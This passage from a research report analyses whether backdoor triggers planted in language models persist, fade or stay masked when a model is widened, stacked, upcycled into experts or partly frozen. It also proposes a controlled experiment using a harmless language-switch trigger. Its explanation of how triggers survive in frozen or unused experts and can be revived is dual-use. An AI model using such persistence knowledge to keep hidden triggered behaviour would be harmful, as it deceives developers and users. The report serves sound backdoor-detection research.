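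Other inherited tendencies persist even when the training data bears on them directly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. With identical training, reward models built from Llama favoured words about individual achievement more than those built from Gemma, which favoured words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Narrowing it further took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons, and a similar number did not close the gap between either family and reward models built from Qwen.

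Such a bias probably comes from a vast amount of pretraining text, while a few hundred documents can implant a trigger, so the bias's durability doesn't show how long a trigger would last. The study does make it less surprising that some of a parent model's behaviour can survive a large amount of further training.

### How the growth operator changes the rate of loss

No one appears to have measured how fast a planted trigger fades after different growth operators, so these effects are derivations too.

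After a network is widened by copying units, the earlier calculation for copied units applies to trigger units that also respond to clean text. Copies that do not respond to clean text weaken only through decay and drift.

Inserting new blocks should mainly increase drift, because training them changes the inputs to every later layer. This can happen even if the trigger's own units stay inactive throughout training.

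Repeating layers can remove the protection a trigger detector gets from being silent on clean text. A unit is silent because its weights do not match the inputs it gets from clean text, and the second copy of a layer gets different inputs. Some copies of the detector may therefore respond to ordinary text in their new position, and training on that text would then change them. The first copies in SOLAR's layout get their original inputs at step zero, so they should stay unchanged for longer when trained on clean text. An experimenter could check this before training by recording how often each copy of the detector is active on clean text.

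Upcycling can shrink the direct gradient to each expert. Suppose a layer has E identical experts, each token uses k of them with equal weights of 1/k, and the router chooses at random. Each expert then processes k/E of the tokens and receives 1/k of the usual gradient from each, or 1/E of the parent's gradient overall. With eight experts, a trigger unit copied into each one would change an eighth as fast as in the parent under plain gradient descent. Adam removes most of this difference by rescaling the gradients.

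Once the router specializes, averages over the experts describe the trigger's behaviour poorly. One expert may process much of the text that resembles the trigger or the planted response, while another processes mostly code. The part of the trigger in the first expert would change faster, and the ASR would increasingly depend on which expert the triggered tokens reach.

### Experts that receive no tokens

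In the extreme case, an expert receives no tokens. Nakamura and colleagues' model came close when its router kept choosing the same two of eight copied experts. An unused expert gets no gradient from the language loss, so it keeps the parent's weights, including its share of the trigger, except for changes from weight decay and a few steps of leftover momentum.

The effect of weight decay on an unused expert depends on the optimizer's implementation. Some optimizers skip weights that have no gradient, so the expert stays exactly as it was. Others treat the missing gradient as zero and still apply decay, which at the settings used above would leave about 37% of each weight after 100,000 steps.

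The expert's output shrinks much more than its weights do. An ordinary ReLU layer without biases multiplies two shrunken matrices, so its output falls to about 14% of the original. A gated layer multiplies three, so its output falls to about 5% if the gate is roughly linear. But decay doesn't change the direction of any weight, so an experimenter can calculate the exact shrinkage factor from the learning-rate schedule, divide the weights by it, and recover the parent's feed-forward layer, up to rounding error.

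An experimenter can test whether such an expert still supports the trigger by restoring its scale and forcing the triggered tokens through it. If the ASR returns, the trigger was diluted. If the ASR does not return, the expert may have lost the trigger, or it may be intact but receiving different inputs because attention and the other layers have kept training. Giving the expert the parent's original inputs would separate these two explanations.

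An unused expert preserves the parent's weights well but does little to maintain the planted response, because the router sends it no tokens. It could become active again if the developer changes the load-balancing rule or trains on a new kind of text. The planted response might then partly return without any poisoned data, although this would be unlikely at first if the expert's weights had decayed heavily.

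### What freezing leaves untouched

Freezing protects much more of a trigger, because frozen weights receive neither gradient updates nor weight decay. Cao and colleagues use freezing in their upcycling method. In each converted layer, the parent's feed-forward layer becomes a general expert, and copies of it become a legal and a biomedical expert. The routing weights sum to one, so the enlarged model initially matches the parent.

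The router is first trained on 256 examples from each domain, including general text. General inputs should go to the general expert, while legal and biomedical inputs should avoid the expert for the other domain. The model is then adapted to one domain at a time. Legal training changes only the legal expert and the router, leaving the general and biomedical experts, the attention layers and the embeddings fixed.

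The method had the best average in both domains. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 68.4 on biomedical tasks and 69.0 on legal ones, compared with 66.2 and 60.3 before adaptation. A developer could therefore freeze most of the parent for performance alone and unknowingly preserve a trigger.

Training can hide the trigger but cannot overwrite it, as with *LLaMA Pro*'s frozen blocks. If an experimenter sends every token to the general expert with a routing weight of one, the model computes exactly what the parent did, so the parent's ASR must return however long the domain training lasted. This check is stronger than similar checks for other operators, because most of those are exact only at step zero.

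With normal routing, the ASR could vary with the subject of the prompt. On general text, the router should favour the intact general expert. On legal text, the legal expert may supply part of the output, and its copy of the trigger may have changed. If each expert supplies half the output and the legal expert has lost the trigger entirely, the feed-forward part of the response falls to half strength. The router chooses experts separately for each token, so the experimenter should record which experts process the trigger words and the start of the response, as well as the subject of the prompt.

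LightningLM's largest model preserves its inherited expert weights differently. Shravan stored them in compressed form and trained small additional matrices, called low-rank adapters, on top, so the optimizer tracked 2.26 billion adapter parameters instead of the more than 100 billion in the experts. He had planned to merge the adapters into the stored weights at intervals, but training diverged when he tried this at full size, so the released model keeps them separate. Removing the adapters should therefore restore the experts' starting weights, including any part of a trigger they held. It would not undo training elsewhere in the model, and the small errors from compression could be enough on their own to break a trigger with a narrow lead.

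## An experiment that compares the operators

Nine searches of arXiv found no study that plants a trigger in a model and follows it through widening, stacking or upcycling. The searches paired backdoors with Net2Net, layer stacking, depth up-scaling, upcycling and model grafting, and also covered backdoor fingerprints in expanded models, poisoned experts and inherited behaviour. They did not cover the wider web, so they could have missed an experiment described only in a blog post or a company document. Research on how backdoors survive when a model is reused mostly concerns other kinds of reuse. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), for example, lists distillation, compression, prompt tuning and adaptation to new tasks, but not enlargement.

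The closest measured result is in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (Lok, 2026). Lok enlarged a 12-block language model from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 blocks on top. Each new block was a copy of an original one, with its output multiplied by a gate that started at zero. On a held-out batch, the grown model's output scores matched the parent's exactly. Lok then froze the original weights and trained only the new blocks and their gates, first on books and then on code. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, the parent's training domain, rose from 28 to 481. The old skill no longer appeared in the model's behaviour, even though the added capacity survived, with all 36 gates still giving the model independent ways to change its output.

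In this report's terms, that skill was masked. The original weights never changed, so setting the gates back to zero would restore the parent. But Lok planted no trigger, and every grown model came from the same parent, so the results can't show how much the outcome varies between parents.

### Parents, operators and controls

The design below is a proposal. A switch from English to German makes a good planted response because it is harmless and easy to count. The parent could be a transformer with 12 blocks, a width of 768, 12 attention heads and 3,072 hidden units per feed-forward layer. It would have about 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

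Eight triggered parents would each have a clean twin with the same initial weights and data order. The triggered parent trains on documents that each contain an English passage, the trigger and then a German passage. Its twin trains on the same passages as separate documents, without the trigger. Both models therefore get the same German text, but only the triggered parent can learn to associate the trigger with German. Ordinary German should stay in the training data after growth. Otherwise, a model that has forgotten German will look like one that has lost its trigger.

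Each pair should use a different trigger string. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier studies of persistence planted very few backdoors, and that *Sleeper Agents* planted only two. With so few, a result could depend on the particular strings.

Each operator doubles the parent to 170 million parameters. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* found that doubling was the most reliable growth factor for faster training, and that beyond some factor it is better to train from scratch.

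| Treatment | Starting weights of the larger model | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact widening | One extra copy of every head and hidden unit, with outgoing weights halved | 170 million |
| Random padding | The same number of extra heads and units, with random weights | 170 million |
| Inert depth | Two extra copies of blocks 4–9, with gates at zero | 170 million |
| Repeated depth | The same extra blocks, with gates at one | 170 million |
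| Exact upcycling | Four copies of every second feed-forward layer, two used per token, with routing weights that sum to one | 113 million |
| Partial resetting | The same experts, with half the hidden units in each reset separately | 113 million |

Both widening treatments keep the residual stream at its original width, so they need no corrections for normalization or the output layer. Dropout lets exact copies diverge during training, and every treatment uses the same dropout rate.

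The depth treatments use the layer order from *UpLoop* (2026), a method for training looped transformers. This order runs the first and last quarters of the smaller model once and the middle half three times. A 12-block parent becomes blocks 1–3, then 4–9 three times, then 10–12. Because the two treatments differ only in the starting value of the gates, comparing them isolates the effect of letting the repeated blocks act immediately.

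Random padding should place random values only in the new heads and units. The shrink-zero-perturb operator in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* would not isolate the effect of padding, because it also changes the inherited weights. Its noise alone, which has a standard deviation of 1/√width, would shift the input to every inherited unit by about 1.

Three kinds of control are needed:

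- Dense continuation shows how fast the trigger fades without growth.
- Models of each larger shape, trained from scratch on clean data, show how well that shape performs and how often it switches to German without any inherited trigger.
- Every operator also enlarges the clean twin. These models show which changes come from the operator itself, and serve as the never-triggered controls for relearning.

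Models trained from scratch should use the parent's architecture and training settings, even if better ones exist. *OLMoE* (2024), which compared an upcycled mixture of experts with one trained from scratch, notes that some of the choices made for the dense model constrain its upcycled version. For example, the parent's initialization can't be changed afterwards.

A trigger planted in a full-size model would be a poor substitute for these controls, because the effect of size is unclear. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that one attack kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues, however, found higher attack success rates in larger models. Neither study enlarged a model, and the two used different methods to plant the trigger, so their conflicting results can't be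 used to correct for size in a grown model.

The whole design takes 152 training runs, with 1.7 billion training tokens for each parent and 3.4 billion for each later run. This requires roughly 5 × 10²⁰ operations, leaving out embeddings and the output layer and allowing for the longer runs described below. One accelerator sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about two weeks.

### Differences that could pass for an operator effect

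All six treatments have the same number of parameters, but a token passes through only two-thirds as many of them in the upcycled models, so comparing the models at equal training tokens differs from comparing them at equal computation. With equal tokens, every model sees the same clean text, and the comparison shows which operator loses more of the trigger for a given amount of that text. With equal computation, the upcycled models get 1.5 times as many tokens as the widened and deepened ones, and dense continuation gets twice as many. This comparison shows what a developer with a fixed budget would end up with.

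One set of runs is enough to answer both questions. Every model trains on 3.4 billion tokens. The upcycled models then continue to 5.1 billion, and dense continuation to 6.8 billion. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up. If it fell towards the end of each run, models with different token budgets would have different learning rates at the same token count.

The methods also differ in how they treat optimizer state, which is easy to overlook. *UpLoop* copies Adam's running averages along with the layers. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* assumes that the developer has only the weights, so the averages restart from zero. This reset alone could harm a trigger, because Adam's first step afterwards moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, even in units that ordinary text barely activates.

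Random weights have no Adam averages to copy, so the main comparison should reset these averages everywhere, including in dense continuation. Comparing this with a second version of dense continuation that keeps them would show the effect of the reset without growth.

The learning rate could also favour one operator. In a simple regression task, *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* found that settings tuned on the small network worked less well as the growth factor rose. This affected Net2Net less than shrink-zero-perturb or training from scratch. An experimenter should use the same learning rate for every treatment in the main comparison, then repeat the comparison with a rate tuned for each treatment. If the ranking of operators changes, the first ranking partly reflected the learning rate.

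### Separating the operator from the damage it does

The largest confound is the damage at step zero. Shravan reports, from session records of the first LightningLM conversion, that the dense model had a loss of about 2.9, the operator he chose started at 5.0 to 5.8, and the rejected SVD method started near 12. If a trigger disappeared after such a conversion, the cause might be where the operator put the weights, or it might be that any change this disruptive would have broken the trigger.

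To separate the two, the experimenter can match the amount of disruption across operators. Disruption can be measured as the KL divergence from the parent on ordinary text, with targets such as 0.1 and 0.5 nats per token. Adding noise can bring widened and upcycled models up to each target. In deepened models, the experimenter can set the gates between zero and one to move the added blocks gradually from inert to repeated. The experimenter can also scale the outputs of the new units in the random-padding treatment and vary the share of units reset in the resetting treatment. Adding noise to the parent without enlarging it gives a baseline in which disruption is the only change.

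If the attack success rate is the same across operators at a given divergence, disruption explains the result. If the rate still differs, the arrangement of the weights matters too. The experimenter should measure divergence on triggered prompts separately.

The experiment should also test each operator on triggers stored in different parts of the parent. BADMOE shows that an experimenter can place a trigger in chosen components. Blocking the gradients to all other weights could confine learning of the poisoned documents to a few hidden units in one set of parents, to all the feed-forward layers in a second, and to selected attention heads in a third. Ablation must then confirm that each trigger depends on the intended components. Parents trained normally should remain the main test, because a trigger forced into chosen components may behave differently from one learned when every weight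 is free to change.

Six operators, three levels of disruption and three storage patterns make 54 combinations for each seed, though some may not be feasible because the operator already exceeds the lower disruption targets. Measurements at step zero need no training, so the experimenter can measure every feasible combination and continue training only the informative ones.

### What to measure

The measurements should start before any training and then follow a roughly logarithmic schedule, such as steps 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.

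ASR can stay high while the planted response loses most of its lead, so the experiment also needs a continuous measure. One option uses a fixed German continuation y of T tokens after each English prompt x:

S = (1/T) [log p(y | x, real trigger) − log p(y | x, fake trigger)].

S is the advantage, in nats per token, that the real trigger gives to the German text. A general increase in the probability of German raises both terms, so it largely cancels out. The experimenter should also record the probability of German text after German prompts, to check that the model can still write German.

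The experiment should count false activations on a separate test set of inputs with one trigger word replaced, the trigger words reordered, part of the trigger missing, or no trigger. It should also report clean loss, but not as a substitute for these counts. Hu and colleagues found that poisoning did not reduce their models' capabilities, so ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

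Component ablations should be repeated after growth. In a widened model, the experimenter has to disable all copies of a head together, since disabling one of two copies leaves the other to supply half the output. In an upcycled model, it's also useful to count the experts that receive tokens. Shravan reports that when LightningLM's 20 experts were cloned to make 460, the number of unused experts rose from 27 to 168 over a few hundred steps. Those counts also come from session records, and the released model used a different initialization. But they show how quickly parts of an expanded model can fall out of use, along with any part of the trigger they contain.

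### The relearning test

When the ASR has fallen close to zero, the experimenter first applies the dilution tests, such as closing gates or bypassing added blocks. If these tests do not restore the response, relearning can help distinguish masking from overwriting.

The test starts from the final checkpoints of a grown triggered model and its clean twin, which was enlarged by the same operator and trained on the same later data. The experimenter then trains both on the same small set of triggered examples and counts the steps each takes to reach an ASR of 50%. The head start is the clean twin's step count divided by the triggered model's, so if the clean twin takes 400 steps and the triggered model takes 200, the head start is 2.

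That head start may not come from remembering the trigger. A model that once learned to switch languages after an odd string might learn any such switch more easily. Fresh copies of both models should therefore also learn a new trigger that neither has seen. If t is the number of steps required, the specific head start is

H = log(t_clean,old / t_triggered,old) − log(t_clean,new / t_triggered,new).

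Suppose the clean twin needs 400 steps to learn the new trigger and the triggered model needs 250. The triggered model's general advantage is then 400/250 = 1.6. Dividing the old trigger's ratio of 2 by 1.6 leaves a factor of only 1.25 that is specific to the old trigger. Randomly assigning strings to the "old" and "new" roles prevents the strings in one role from being easier to learn on average.

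A general advantage suggests that the machinery for switching languages survived, and a specific one suggests that something about the original trigger did too. Under the definition used here, the behaviour counts as masked if there is a clear total head start on the old trigger, and H then indicates which part of the mechanism survived.

The threshold for the head start is fixed in advance at 1.25. The verdict is "masked" if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the threshold, "overwritten" if the whole interval lies below it, and undecided otherwise. Eight pairs are enough to detect only fairly large effects. If the logarithm of the head start has a standard deviation of 0.2 between pairs, the interval extends about 18% above the estimate. The speech models that relearned a lost language had a head start of only about 1.17, which would be too small to distinguish from no head start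 with eight pairs. With twelve pairs, the interval would extend about 14% above the estimate.

### Prompts are not replicates

A model can give no planted responses in a test even if its true rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none on 200 independent triggered prompts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 1.5%. A result of 0 out of 200 is therefore still compatible with a model that gives the planted response to one triggered prompt in 70.

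More prompts reduce that uncertainty, but they can't show what an operator does to other parents. Suppose the ASR is 95% in four of eight grown models and zero in the other four, with 1,000 prompts for each model. Treating all 8,000 prompts as independent gives an average of 47.5% with a margin of about 1 point. The correct margin, which treats the eight models as the replicates, is about 42 points. The average describes none of the models, so a plot should show each one separately.

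Having few seeds also limits claims of reliability. If the trigger survives in all eight parents, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% by the same calculation. Applying an operator to each parent several times, with new random choices each time, helps to separate variation in the operator from variation between parents, but it does not increase the number of parents.

### Checking that the growth worked

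A conversion bug can look just like a destroyed trigger. Shravan describes one from an early attempt to expand LightningLM from 9 billion to 120 billion parameters. The converter saved the enlarged tensors (arrays of weights) under the smaller model's names, but the larger model used different ones. The loading function was set to allow mismatches, so it skipped those tensors, left the corresponding weights random and reported success.

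The checkpoint had the right size, the parameter count was correct, and training began with a finite loss. The only sign of the error was a first-step loss of about 2.95, compared with about 2.55 for the corrected model. Both figures come from saved logs, and Shravan says the released model used the corrected version. A gap of 0.4 nats is small enough to be mistaken for an effect of the operator. In a trigger experiment, the random weights might remove the response completely and lead the experimenter to blame the growth rule.

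Shravan's fix was to build the checkpoint from the larger model's own list of names and to require strict loading, which stops with an error if any tensor is missing or misnamed. Strict loading does not show that each tensor contains the right values, so the experiment needs further checks:

- For an exact operator, the parent and the grown model should give the same output scores, up to rounding error, on ordinary, triggered and near-trigger prompts.
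- For an inexact operator, the experimenter can run the same conversion code with the noise and reset ratio set to zero. The result should match the parent before either is turned on.
- Inert blocks need a direct comparison of weights. Their gates multiply everything by zero, so a block full of random numbers would pass the output test as easily as a correct copy.

A mistake in the data mix could let poisoned documents into the clean phase, so the experimenter should also search the batches that the data loader actually produces for the trigger string. LightningLM's training had a similar mistake. It was supposed to take 8% of each batch from a protected set of data, but a fixed count in the code raised the share to around 57% for about 23,000 steps, according to Shravan's session records.

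### Fingerprints as evidence of lineage

In a controlled experiment, the ancestry of each model is known, but extending the work to published models requires a way to check which parent each one came from. Researchers have tried two kinds of fingerprint on enlarged models.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compare models by their attention weights. They calculate the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer, normalize the resulting curves across depth, and correlate them between models. Upcycling usually copies attention unchanged, so it should preserve these curves. They plot Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B against the dense Qwen-1.8B model that its developers upcycled and report strong similarity, but they give no correlation for the pair.

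The method suits upcycling better than added depth. When two models have different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter curve to the length of the longer one, but repeating layers doesn't stretch the curve evenly. If the standard deviation rose steadily with depth in a 32-layer parent, SOLAR's layer order would give a correlation of only about 0.87 between the parent's and child's curves at step zero, even though every layer is an exact copy. Yoon and colleagues also do not guarantee the method below one billion parameters, so the small models proposed here would need a direct comparison of weights.

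The study's most contentious claim is that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. Huawei has denied building the model by further training another company's. The correlations between the two models range from 0.867 to 0.973 across the four matrices and average 0.927, while most pairs of models in the study fall between 0.3 and 0.7. That is unusual enough to justify a closer look, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reach about 0.9, and there is no figure for the known upcycled pair to show what correlation upcycling should produce.

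Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare activations instead. In each model, they identify 64 groups of units that tend to be active together, then report the strongest correlation between a group in one model and a group in the other on the same text. SOLAR and its parent, Mistral 7B, scored 0.574, while pairs that Liu and colleagues treat as unrelated scored between 0.17 and 0.38. However, ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which they describe as having the same architecture and partly different training data, scored 0.580. A score at SOLAR's level may therefore reflect a similar training recipe rather than inherited weights.

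Yan, Pan and colleagues (*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, 2023) showed that restructuring a network without changing its outputs can defeat ownership marks stored in its internals. The experiment therefore has to measure weight lineage and behaviour separately.

### Results that would refute the predictions

Some of the earlier predictions follow mathematically from how an operator works, so they can fail only if the code has a bug. The predictions below could be wrong even if the code is correct.

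| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A trigger that fades through changes to copied units' outgoing weights fades faster after widening | Restoring those weights revives the response, but the trigger faded no faster than in dense continuation |
| Repeating only the middle blocks disturbs an early detector less than repeating the whole stack | After full stacking, the model still separates real triggers from fake ones at least as well |
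| Partial resetting weakens feed-forward triggers in proportion to the share reset | The planted token's lead stays level as the share rises |
| Resetting feed-forward units largely spares triggers that depend on attention | Those triggers weaken as much as feed-forward triggers do |
| Concentrated triggers vary more between random draws than spread ones | Both kinds vary equally |
| Extra parameters alone do not protect a trigger | Every exact operator keeps a higher ASR than dense continuation after equal tokens |

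Testing the second prediction requires one extra condition, in which the operator stacks all 12 blocks twice. This condition needs no training because the comparison is at step zero.

The results of two of these tests could have other explanations. Slower fading after every exact operator could come from a learning rate that happens to suit larger models, and the runs with tuned rates would help to check this. Attention triggers might weaken under resetting because their heads receive changed inputs. If feeding those heads the parent's original inputs restores their attention patterns, the heads survived, and the prediction was wrong only in assuming that they would still receive usable inputs.

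### From a planted trigger to a natural disposition

A planted trigger is easy to track because it is artificial, but for the same reason it is limited evidence about preferences or habits that a model learned from ordinary text. These usually come from many sources, and later training text keeps activating, reinforcing or contradicting them.

Natural dispositions also vary in how robust they are. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) studied requests, such as naming a random popular butterfly, to which the instruction-tuned model Olmo-3-7B-SFT kept giving the same answer. It scored the depth of each bias by how well it survived when the request was reframed. The tuned model and its pretrained parent shared a top answer on 20.7% of the shallowest group of prompts and 62.3% of the deepest. This trend suggests that deeper biases more often come from pretraining, although tuning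 could have taught the same answer again. Most of the biases could not be traced to a particular training example. A trigger with one fixed condition may behave more like some of these biases than others.

How the experimenter plants the trigger also matters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a fixed procedure that recovered trigger tokens from the weights of fine-tuned models, including models with trigger designs and architectures not used to develop it. Its miss rate was 25% across four tests on one architecture. If fine-tuned triggers can be recovered from the weights this way, they may be stored more compactly than habits acquired over a whole pretraining run. Planting the trigger during pretraining, as in this design, should reduce that difference but will not remove it.

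A planted behaviour could be closer to a natural one if its condition occurred in ordinary text. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* does this by finding clean examples that already fit a hidden rule and changing only their labels. A student model can then learn the rule from the teacher's answers to clean queries. Training a grown model on ordinary text, however, would teach it to drop the rule, because text that met the condition would continue normally. Adding such a behaviour to the experiment would be useful, but it would test resistance to correction more than passive survival.

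The experimenter can also use the same parents to test whether triggers are a good proxy for natural biases. Before growth, the experimenter records the natural biases that appear in both twins, such as a tendency to give one particular answer to an open question, and scores how well each persists when the prompt is reworded. After growth, the experimenter reruns the same prompts to count how many biases each operator preserved. If the operators that preserve the most triggers also preserve the most biases, the trigger is a reasonable stand-in for comparing operators. With only six operators, the two rankings would need a rank correlation of about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experimenter should also check whether the agreement holds within each parent, and separately for shallow and deep biases.
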